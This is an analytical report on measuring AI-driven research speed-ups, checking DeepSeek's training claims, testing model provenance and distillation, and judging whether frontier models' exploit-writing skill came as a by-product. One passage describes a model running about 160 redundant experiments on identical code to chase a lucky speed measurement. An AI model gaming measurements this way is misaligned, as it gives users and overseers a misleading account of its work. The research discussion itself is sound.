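OpenAI explained in its September report that it used an AI classifier to judge outcomes and left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. It also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If monitoring rose from 20% to 60% of the tasks and serving code made up the rest, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. The rate can also fall without the agents getting worse, when researchers who trust them more start to give them harder work.

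Naam argues that agents do much worse on real research than on benchmarks, which also counts against fast compounding. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than in the AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of rapid automation. Four months is short, and a changing mix of tasks may have held the figures down. But OpenAI's September report supports the broader point, since over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention.

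OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents useful. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, values that use at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At those prices, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth a day in October, up from $1,500 in September. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), each researcher's agents worked 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. These figures measure inputs to research, and a company with cheap access to its own models may use them even for work of little value.

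### Why more activity is weak evidence

Lines of code are the easiest output to count. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that the code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But when code takes less effort to produce, people write more of it for less important purposes, and an AI tool may use 200 lines where an engineer would have used 50. Even if the eightfold increase were all real uplift, the speed-up would be only about 1.5-fold under the elasticity implied by Anthropic.

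Epoch AI tried to correct for padding when it studied the public code for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each accepted change. On a small but growing share of days, individual contributors produced changes estimated to take more than 24 hours in total. This measure is better than counting lines, but it relies on the models' judgement. Work on Codex is also product engineering rather than research into new training methods.

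Counts of experiments have similar problems. The number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the company's compute had also grown. More experiments don't necessarily produce more knowledge either. Anthropic's system card describes a case in which a user asked Mythos Preview to make a piece of code faster. After finishing the optimisation, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code to try to get a lucky measurement.

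Besides the misjudgement that METR found, self-reported uplift can overstate progress because it includes time saved on work that researchers would otherwise have skipped. A researcher may use an agent to build a chart in ten minutes that would have taken a day by hand, but would never have made the chart without the agent. Surveys that ask how much faster people work can count that time saving in full, although it adds little to progress.

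Asking where a new model's improvements came from is more informative. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named behind GPT-6 Astra, and said AI models helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was human but started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

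These accounts may understate the AI's contribution, since people tend to remember their own part in a conversation. Enthusiasm can also lead people to overstate it. Anthropic followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own, and found that each contribution was real but smaller than, or different from, what people had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

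Outside testers gave an early version of the same model an unpublished machine-learning problem. It rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Claude Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find and test those four on a simplified version of the problem. They noted that the problem was unusually easy for AI to work on because it was well defined and gave quick, clear feedback.

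If the tools were already speeding up progress a lot, OpenAI's models should be improving much faster than before. On OpenAI's own version of the ECI, they have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 for the field since late 2024. The difference is 17%, and because the indexes and periods differ, some or all of it may have nothing to do with AI tools. A larger effect could still appear later, since agent use has grown most in recent months and models take time to develop.

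### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs. In their simplest calibrated model, this happens if

return to research × effort gained per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1.

The last term is about 6.5, the number of points by which the ECI rises when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. This assumes that a gain in algorithmic efficiency helps as much as an equal increase in training compute. The first term is the ratio of growth in algorithmic efficiency to growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, so it equals 1.

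With these values, a 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms adds 6.5 points to the index. For the next round of improvement to be as large, those 6.5 points must raise research effort 2.7-fold, or roughly 15% per point. If the models raise effort by less, each round is smaller than the last, and progress slows unless the company adds people or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure by spreading Anthropic's reported 4× uplift over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. This gives about 9% per point (4<sup>1/16</sup> ≈ 1.09), which is below the threshold. They consider the 4× very likely an overestimate, and it covers only people's work, not the whole research effort. Greenblatt's 1.6× would give about 3% per point.

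The threshold is uncertain because it depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. Cunningham and colleagues use a rate of threefold a year, from the 2024 regression by Ho and colleagues. The best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter essay is tenfold a year. At that rate, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so the 9% estimate would be enough for a self-sustaining loop. But research effort has probably also started to grow faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold again. According to OpenAI, the share of its research compute that went to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

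The case for compounding is that the return is rising. By Todd's account, Anthropic's staff put their uplift at a median of 2× with Claude Opus 4.6 in February, two months before the 4× survey. If both figures are taken at face value, uplift doubled, which would exceed the 15% threshold if the index rose by fewer than about five points. Better models can also create a second feedback loop by bringing in revenue that pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the feedback appears to be strengthening and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

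Even a strong loop might not last. If AI speeds up only one of two processes that a training run needs, the other soon accounts for most of the cost. Some improvements, such as engineering that gets more out of each chip, also have a ceiling. And if, as Gundlach and colleagues found, some algorithms pay off only in larger training runs, a burst of new ideas may have to wait for more compute. In an extreme version of this, Cunningham and colleagues write capability as

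capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until compute catches up.

The acceleration might also be narrow. AI agents could become very good at optimising code and other work that a computer can check, while research judgement and performance on less well-defined tasks improve slowly. Naam's evidence from real work fits this possibility better than it fits the claim that AI tools hardly help.

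In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters for the chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029. Experts gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave 8%. The forecasts differ partly because they concern different events. An AI system could build the next model by itself without speeding up progress if improvements had become harder to find.

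## Tests that need no help from the developer

Outsiders can test a developer's explanation of its progress if it implies something observable that a rival explanation does not. For example, they can check the claim "We trained this model on 2,048 chips in about two months" by comparing the number of operations the training needed with the most those chips could perform in that time. "We trained it efficiently" is too vague to test. Testers should set the prediction and its margin of error before they look at the evidence, or they can make almost any result fit.

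The value of a passed test depends on how often a false account would pass it. Suppose an outsider gives an account a 50% chance of being true and expects a true account to pass 95% of the time. If a false account would pass 10% of the time, a pass raises the chance to about 90%. If a false account would pass 80% of the time, a pass raises it only to about 54%.

| Test | What goes in | What would count against the account | What it can't settle |
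|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate training compute by two routes | Active parameters and tokens; chip type and chip-hours | The chips would have had to exceed their top speed, or run far outside the usual range | Whether the inputs are true, and what the earlier research cost |
| Repeat a published recipe | An open base model, the method and suitable problems | The gain fails to appear, or random rewards produce it too | Whether the developer followed its own recipe |
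| Test whether one model derives from another | Both models' weights, or one model's training data and the other's outputs | Close similarity between models that are supposed to be unrelated | From weights alone, whether one model learned from the other's outputs |
| Set new, unpublished problems | Problems written after training ended, and older ones of equal difficulty | The score is much lower on the new problems | Which kind of training produced the ability |
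| Forecast the next model | A trend, an interval and a date, all fixed in advance | The next models fall outside the interval | The cause, if rival explanations imply the same trend |

The Chinese company DeepSeek is a good test case because it published its models' weights and unusually detailed accounts of their training. It released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, a month later. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on benchmarks, and many people suspected that DeepSeek had understated what the training cost.

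### Checking the V3 training run

DeepSeek states that V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and that it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens in pretraining. The full training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. One route to the training compute counts the operations that the model needed:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

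The other route counts the operations that the chips could have performed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers at 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, which gives

2.788 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> ≈ 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

The chips therefore had to run at about 33% of their peak. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the institute fills gaps in its database, large training runs typically reach 30–50%. At those rates, V3 should have taken 1.8 to 3.1 million chip-hours, a range that includes DeepSeek's figure. If DeepSeek had claimed 500,000 hours, the chips would have had to run at 185% of their 16-bit peak.

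The percentage depends on the number format. V3's training did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process faster. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* measured the run against an 8-bit peak of 1.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and got 23%. But that is the peak of a slower H800 than the one described in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later DeepSeek paper. The faster version's 8-bit peak is about twice its 16-bit peak, and measuring against that 8-bit peak lowers the figure to about 17%.

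These low percentages count against the suspicion that DeepSeek hid some of the hours, since any hidden hours would make the true percentage even lower. Epoch AI was instead puzzled that the run took so many hours. This is partly because V3's experts sit on different chips, so each token's data has to travel between them. Sending every token to its eight experts over the slower of the cluster's two networks could have taken 11 days of a 55-day run, and that is only one of several such transfers. DeepSeek had to overlap this traffic with calculation and keep much of it on the faster network.

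The check's weakness is that DeepSeek supplied nearly all the inputs. But outsiders can confirm the parameter counts, because the model's files are public. V3 has 58 layers with 256 experts each, and each expert has three grids of 2,048 by 7,168 numbers, so these experts contain about 654 billion parameters in total. Each token uses 8 of the 256 experts in each layer, or about 20 billion of these parameters. Adding the 17 billion parameters outside those experts gives about 37 billion per token, as DeepSeek stated.

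But the weights don't show how many tokens or hours the training took. If DeepSeek had really used twice as many of both, the answer would still be 33%, so the calculation can catch a false account only if its figures are inconsistent with each other.

The later DeepSeek paper reports that 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, which agrees with the original figures for pretraining. The paper puts utilisation at 39% or 44% of the 16-bit peak, depending on how it counts attention, which the simple formula leaves out. The agreement is reassuring, but both sets of figures come from DeepSeek.

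Some sceptics doubted that V3's training run could have been so small because V3 clearly beat Meta's Llama 3 70B, which had taken about twice the compute. Epoch AI attributes the difference to V3's better design and perhaps better data. The regression by Mertens and colleagues also suggests that a twofold advantage is unremarkable, since models from a single developer can differ in efficiency by a factor of 41. Only a far larger efficiency gap could have cast serious doubt on the compute figure.

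For closed models, the test is much weaker. Epoch AI gives each of its compute estimates a 90% interval that spans a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. GPT-4's estimate has the widest interval because it relies on second-hand reports of the model's chips and training time. The top of that interval is almost a thousand times the bottom, so few claims about GPT-4's compute could fail the test.

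### What the run cost leaves out

DeepSeek's V3 became famous for costing $5.6 million. heise online's *DeepSeek* explains that DeepSeek calculated this figure by pricing its chip-hours at a hypothetical rent of $2 each. The company warned that the figure excluded earlier research and ablation experiments. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* blames the public, not DeepSeek, for treating it as the full cost.

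*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* describes some of the excluded work. DeepSeek tried each new technique on small models, tuned it briefly at large scale, and then combined the techniques in a single full run. Before training V3 with 8-bit numbers, for example, it tested the method on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters.

Denain and Wu estimate how large such costs can be. Final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The shares were 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. If V3's run made up a similar share of DeepSeek's spending, that spending would total between $25 million and $58 million. This range is only an illustration, because the three companies' shares cover all the models each released over about a year.

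A utilisation of 33% is compatible with any of these totals and with far larger ones. The check supports the claim that V3 was cheap to train once DeepSeek knew how. It provides no evidence that DeepSeek found its methods cheaply, or that another company could start from nothing and do the same for $5.6 million.

Companies that catch up by learning what works from the leaders should need fewer experiments, so final training runs should take a larger share of their compute. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if its video models' training runs are excluded. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive, which seems right, since it covers only three companies and the estimates have wide error margins.

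### Whether RL alone taught R1 to reason

DeepSeek's best-known scientific claim is that a model can learn to reason through RL alone. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that DeepSeek created R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, by applying RL directly to V3's base model, without first training it on worked examples. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. During training, the model began to review its own work and try other approaches.

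*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1, unlike R1-Zero, started from thousands of example conversations and went through two stages of RL with more supervised training in between. The claim about RL alone therefore has to be judged by R1-Zero. In mathematics, R1-Zero had most of R1's ability. Nature Asia gives scores on one benchmark of 77.9% for R1-Zero and 79.8% for R1.

If the claim is true, the recipe should work for other people. Epoch AI estimated what a full-size repeat would take:

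8,000 steps × 1,024 problems × 64 attempts × 4,000 tokens ≈ 2 trillion tokens.

At 8 FLOP per active parameter for each token, this comes to about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, or around $1 million. As a rough cross-check, two trillion tokens of V3's output would have cost $2.2 million at DeepSeek's original price and $600,000 at its discounted one.

The estimate uses the number of problems and attempts from an earlier DeepSeek project, and Epoch AI considers this its largest uncertainty. It puts the compute for R1-Zero's RL at almost a fifth of V3's pretraining compute, whereas Khatri and colleagues put it at 3.75%. The fivefold gap suggests how rough an outside estimate becomes when the developer does not publish two of the inputs.

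The basic recipe has held up in outside experiments, most of them on much smaller models. But as the random-reward experiments on Qwen showed, an apparent replication can succeed for the wrong reason. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also notes that the reasoning problems used to train R1-Zero came from unknown sources, so a failed replication might only mean that the testers chose different problems.

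A stronger version of the claim is that RL created the habit of self-checking. If so, the base model shouldn't show it. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* found that phrases such as "wait" or "alternatively" often signal that the model is reconsidering, so a tester can count them in answers from before and after training. Liu and colleagues reported in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that base models already showed such behaviour. This fits the finding by Yue and colleagues that base models could produce valid reasoning on very hard questions, though rarely. The stronger version is therefore probably wrong. RL seems to have made an existing habit more frequent and more useful, though counting phrases can't show whether reconsidering corrects any mistakes.

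The claim also assumes that V3's base model had not already learned to reason from another company's model. If its pretraining data contained many solutions written by such a model, RL might only have brought out an ability the base model had gained through distillation. A modest number of solutions could be enough. DeepSeek's last round of supervised training for R1 used about 600,000 reasoning examples, and Epoch AI took this as evidence that limited training on such examples can turn a base model into a competent reasoner.

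DeepSeek submitted its R1 paper to peer review, and Nature published it in September 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* reports that the company let outside scientists examine its models, which is rare for an AI company. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* says the team responded to reviewers by adding details about the kinds of training data and about safety.

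On distillation, DeepSeek's team told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though it accepted that the base model's web data would have included whatever AI-written text was already online. The denial is specific enough that evidence of deliberate copying would refute it. But peer reviewers don't audit 14.8 trillion tokens of training data, so for now readers have to take DeepSeek's word for it.

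Researchers could avoid this problem by running the recipe on a base model whose training data are public, such as Ai2's OLMo, after searching the data for reasoning written by other models. Success would show that RL can produce long reasoning without hidden distillation, but it wouldn't prove that R1-Zero came about that way.

### The distillation accusations of 2026

In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Denain and Wu relay Anthropic's claim that MiniMax ran the largest campaign, collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. That is about 16 times the 800,000 examples in R1's last round of supervised training, so the volume was large enough to matter.

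The count comes from Anthropic's customer records, which outsiders can't inspect. Even an exact count would show only how many answers the accounts obtained, not what MiniMax did with them. A company might collect a rival's answers to compare products. Thirteen million is a lot for that purpose, but proving distillation requires evidence from the model that supposedly learned from the answers.

Evidence from a model's behaviour can be weak too. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu give this little weight, because GLM-5 could have picked up the habit from AI-written text on the web. The evidence would be more useful if GLM-5 were compared with other models trained on web text from the same period. There is no need to suspect distillation if those models call themselves Claude just as often, but the suspicion grows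 if only GLM-5 does so.

An accuser could set up a better test in advance, without the accused company's cooperation. It could give suspected accounts a few odd but harmless answers, deposit a sealed copy with a third party, and look for the same oddities in the rival's next model. A negative result would mean little, though, because the rival might have filtered those answers out.

### Tests of a model's origin

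Statistical tests work much better when the weights of both models are available. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests for whether two models began from separate random weights or one was built from the other.

The method relies on the order of units within a network's layers being arbitrary. Reordering the units, along with their connections, leaves the model's answers unchanged. There is therefore no reason for similar units to be in the same positions in two models trained separately. But if a developer starts from someone else's model and trains it further, unit 17 in the new model will usually still resemble unit 17 in the old one.

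The test measures how similar two models are, then shuffles the units of one many times, measuring again after each shuffle. If the models are independent, the original order is no more likely to give the closest match than any shuffled one. With 99 shuffles, it has a 1% chance of doing so by luck, so such a result has a p-value of 0.01. The calculation is exact under mild assumptions about how one of the models was trained, whatever data the two models learned from.

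Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models that share the Llama 2 design, which makes 210 pairs. The tests identified all 69 related pairs. They even worked for Llemma, whose developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2 70B.

A developer could hide a model's origin from the basic test by reordering the model's units after training. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that matches up similar units before comparing models. It can compare models of different designs and still worked after whole layers were retrained, but it doesn't give exact p-values. It can also locate borrowed parts, such as the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta used to initialize the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

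These tests can refute a claim that a company trained its open model from scratch. They can't detect distillation, because a student model starts from its own random weights even if it learned everything from another model's outputs. Zhu and colleagues explicitly count such a pair as independent. Only someone with access to Claude's weights could test DeepSeek's models against Claude's, and a finding of independence would not refute the accusation of distillation.

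*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents exact tests for cases where outsiders can see only a model's outputs. They test whether a second model, or a piece of text, is independent of a first model. The tester needs the first model's training data, and either very many tokens from the second model or the resources to retrain several models. Few developers publish their training data, so for closed models only the original developer could run the test, and the public would have to trust a result from the developer making the accusation.

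### New problems

To check whether a model's score reflects ability or memory, a tester can write new problems after the developer has finished training and match them in difficulty with older, published ones. If the model does much worse on the new problems, memorization or practice on very similar problems probably explains part of its old score. Testing several models helps show whether the new problems are just harder, since that would lower every model's score. If contamination is the cause, the scores would drop mainly for models that had seen the old problems in training.

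Small sets of problems give imprecise scores. If a model solves half of 30 new problems, the 95% interval around its score extends roughly 18 percentage points either way, so a 10-point drop could easily be chance. With 200 new problems and 200 old ones, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, and a 10-point drop is just detectable.

The problems also become less useful once a tester sends them to a company's servers, because the company then has a copy. And a good result on new problems supports several explanations equally well. If R1 solved them all, that would count against memorisation, but the ability could still have come from RL, distillation or better pretraining data.

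### Forecasts for the next model

A forecast tests an explanation of progress over time, and the developer can't adjust its account to fit data that doesn't exist yet. The baseline comes from the paper behind the ECI, in which Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). If that pace continues, the best model should be about 0.28 units better after six months.

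Suppose a developer claims that AI tools have doubled its rate of progress. Its best model should then gain 0.55 units in six months, 0.28 more than the baseline. That difference isn't much larger than the spread among leading models at any one time (the ten best in the paper lay within about 0.2 units of one another), so one unusually good or bad release could reverse the conclusion. After a year the difference would be 0.55 units, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

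Even then, the forecast would test only whether the doubling happens, since twice as many researchers or a large enough increase in chips might produce the same curve. To test the cause, the forecast has to include a condition under which the explanations imply different results. For example, if AI tools are responsible, the gain should shrink at a company that restricts its agents for several months but keeps its staff and chips. Outsiders can write such a forecast without help, but they can score it only if they learn what the company did with its agents, staff and chips.

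## Whether a dangerous ability was trained for or came as a by-product

Some safety decisions depend on why a model has a particular skill, not on why it improved overall. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, partly because it was so good at writing exploits, programs that attack software through its flaws. Anthropic said this skill was a by-product of general improvement.

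If a dangerous skill is a by-product of general ability, any model of similar ability will have it too, whoever builds it. Leaving out security training won't prevent it, and restricting access to one model only helps until other developers catch up. If the skill came from training aimed at it, developers can choose not to do that training, and regulators could write rules about it. Both explanations may also be partly right. A developer might train a model to find and repair security flaws, and the model might become better at exploiting them as a result. The developer could then avoid the dangerous skill only by giving up some of the defensive one.

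### What the developers claim

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," and add that they "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". This directly follows results on crashing programs and building exploits, so "these capabilities" most naturally means those skills. The statement doesn't rule out training on related work, such as finding or fixing flaws. The news article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks at all, which is a stronger claim than Carlini and colleagues make.

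Anthropic had trained an earlier model on closely related tasks. According to Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), Claude's security skills were at first by-products of making a generally useful assistant. But for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a small research team worked on improving the model's ability to find flaws in code, patch them and test simulated networks for weaknesses. The team avoided work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploitation. If Anthropic trained Mythos Preview similarly, its statement could be literally true even though much of the skill came from training on related tasks.

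OpenAI's account changed within two months. In December 2025, *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* attributed three jumps in security skill, starting with GPT-5-Codex, to general progress. In February 2026, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* described that model as the first the company had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". Together, the statements imply that the earlier jumps came without direct training of this kind. That supports the by-product explanation, although "directly" doesn't rule out related training any more than Anthropic's "explicitly" does.

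The by-product explanation is harder to apply to OpenAI's later models, because they may have had the same direct training. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI gives this rating to models that can, with suitable tools and access, find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction.

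Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that Google also limits access to its most capable security model, Flash Cyber. But a company would have reason to limit access whether the skill was a training goal or a by-product.

### Comparing the skill with the general score

Benchmark scores mostly rise together, which is why the ECI can summarise them in one number. That number also predicts what a model should score on a security benchmark. The gap between the actual and predicted scores is the residual, which in log-odds is

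residual = ln(y/(1 − y)) − α(C − D).

Here y is the actual score, C is the model's general capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. Testers should estimate C without using any security benchmarks, because otherwise the security score would help to predict itself. In an invented example, a model is predicted to score 60% but scores 80%, so its residual is about 0.98 in log-odds. If scores on this benchmark usually rise by 0.2 in log-odds a month, the model's security skill is about five months ahead of its general ability.

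The blog post *How good is Mythos?* provides most of the data this test needs for Mythos Preview by comparing the model with trends in public scores from several developers. Across the security benchmarks, the model was about 0.75 months ahead of the trend, and the 90th percentile of the estimate was 2.6 months. In general capability, it was one or two months ahead, depending on the benchmarks included. Its lead in security was therefore no larger than its lead in general capability, as we would expect if its security skill came as a by-product. The estimates are rough because several of the trends are based on only a handful of scores.

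A small residual is weak evidence, though, because it can also appear when a developer has trained for the skill. OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.3-Codex, the model it trained directly to find flaws, show this:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag security challenges | 67.4% | 77.6% | 0.52 |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a desktop computer) | 38.2% | 64.7% | 1.09 |
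| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 64.0% | 77.3% | 0.65 |
| SWE-Lancer IC Diamond (freelance programming) | 76.0% | 81.4% | 0.32 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software projects) | 56.4% | 56.8% | 0.02 |

The four other benchmarks rose by an average of 0.52, the same as the security score. The comparison is crude because the four gains differ widely and capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system, test more than finding flaws. Still, anyone who relied on the residual would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had done no special training.

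Comparing a model with the trend can also miss deliberate training. Once several developers train their models for security, those models raise the trend, so a new model that was also trained for security looks ordinary against it.

A large residual can mislead in the other direction, by suggesting special training that didn't happen. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call the model's exploit-writing a "step-change". But as with other long agent tasks, a complete exploit usually needs several steps to work in sequence, so a general gain in reliability on each step could produce a jump like this without special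 training.

Recall of published answers is a less likely explanation, because Mythos Preview also found flaws that nobody had known about. It could still have learned from descriptions of similar flaws.

### Comparing developers

If security skill is a by-product of general ability, models with similar general scores should be similarly good at security, whoever made them. The UK's AI Security Institute has tracked these skills since 2023, building progressively harder tests. It called Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

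*How good is Mythos?* relays AISI's results on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 28 steps in its best attempt. Mythos Preview completed all 32 in three of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten, a difference that could easily be chance. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were also nearly level on CyberGym, a benchmark based on flaws in real software, at 83.1% and 81.8%. GPT-5.5 had caught up within about four weeks of Mythos Preview's announcement.

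Irregular, a security-testing company that worked with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

This pattern fits the by-product explanation, but it would also appear if both companies had trained for related skills, as both say they have at some point. A better comparison would include a developer that had done no security training. If its model had the same general score but much weaker security skills, that would be evidence against the by-product explanation. Open models with public training data would suit this test, but they would have to be capable enough to show the skill.

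How quickly GPT-5.5 caught up matters more for planning than where the skill came from. As long as the leading developers all train on defensive security work, planners can reasonably expect their models to reach similar levels of offensive skill within months of one another.

### Looking for close relatives in the training tasks

Outsiders can compare models using published scores, but they need the developer's list of training tasks to check whether a model was trained on tasks closely related to a skill. The list would have to cover every stage of training, including examples written by earlier models, because a model could learn security skills from a predecessor that had been trained for them.

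Someone would then have to decide which tasks count as close relatives of the dangerous ability. Writing exploits obviously counts, finding security flaws probably does, and ordinary bug fixing is harder to classify. A model that learns to trace a failing test to its cause is practising much of what a security researcher does, but no developer of coding models could leave out that training. If it is enough to produce the dangerous ability, then the ability is a by-product for practical purposes.

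Even a complete list of training tasks would show only that the model had practised tasks related to the dangerous ability. The developer would have to train the model again without those tasks to measure how much they had helped.

### Removing hazardous text before training

Researchers have run experiments of this kind on hazardous knowledge, mainly in biology, by removing text before pretraining and comparing the resulting models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered text. For the others, a program flagged every document containing two or more listed terms related to biological threats.

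The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the main pretraining collection and 9.36% of a smaller collection used at the end. A milder version filtered the main collection the same way but had a classifier check the flagged documents in the smaller one, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered ones didn't learn from less text.

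The team tested the filtered models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second format, which scored each answer separately without showing the model the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

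To test whether filtering had only made the knowledge harder to reach, the team trained the models further on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology text, over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. This is good evidence that filtering had kept the models from learning most of the knowledge.

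The by-product explanation is only partly right for this kind of knowledge. The unfiltered model learned about biological threats from ordinary web text, although its developers had not aimed to teach it about them. But the filtered models kept their general ability without this knowledge, so it did not follow automatically from general ability. Developers can therefore choose whether to build a model with this hazardous knowledge or an equally capable one without it.

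Anthropic's study found a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models from scratch on the same number of examples. One model in each pair learned from unfiltered data. The other learned from data with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons removed if a classifier had marked it as harmful. Filtering lowered the score on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on general knowledge, science, code, prose or mathematics.

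The study describes this as a 33% reduction, because it counts only the part of the score above the 25% expected from guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%.

The model therefore kept two-thirds of its small advantage over guessing. The classifier may have missed some hazardous text, or the model may have worked out answers from ordinary science. Classifying the text is difficult. One classifier did best on artificial test documents, but when the team added it as a second check on real data, the filtered model answered the hazardous questions slightly better than the unfiltered one.

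Both studies used models far less capable than today's best and tested them with multiple-choice questions, so they don't show whether filtering would stop a frontier model from helping with a real project. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when given a passage containing the answer, so filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to use them. The researchers suspect that filtering works best for precise facts that appear in only a small part of the training text, and less well for general tendencies such as writing abusive text.

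Writing exploits probably depends less on rare facts than answering these biology questions does. A model with strong coding and reasoning skills can read a program, guess where it might fail and test the guess. Filtering out all the training data useful for this would also remove much of the data that makes the model good at programming. The biology results therefore give little reason to think that filtering would have prevented Mythos Preview from developing its security skills.

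A direct test would be to train two versions of a capable coding model, one with security text and tasks and one without, and compare how well they write exploits when their general scores are equal. If the version without security material did nearly as well, that would be strong evidence for Anthropic's by-product explanation. If it did much worse, developers would have more choice over whether a model gains this ability than that explanation implies.

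## An inside test: Anthropic's explanation of its faster progress

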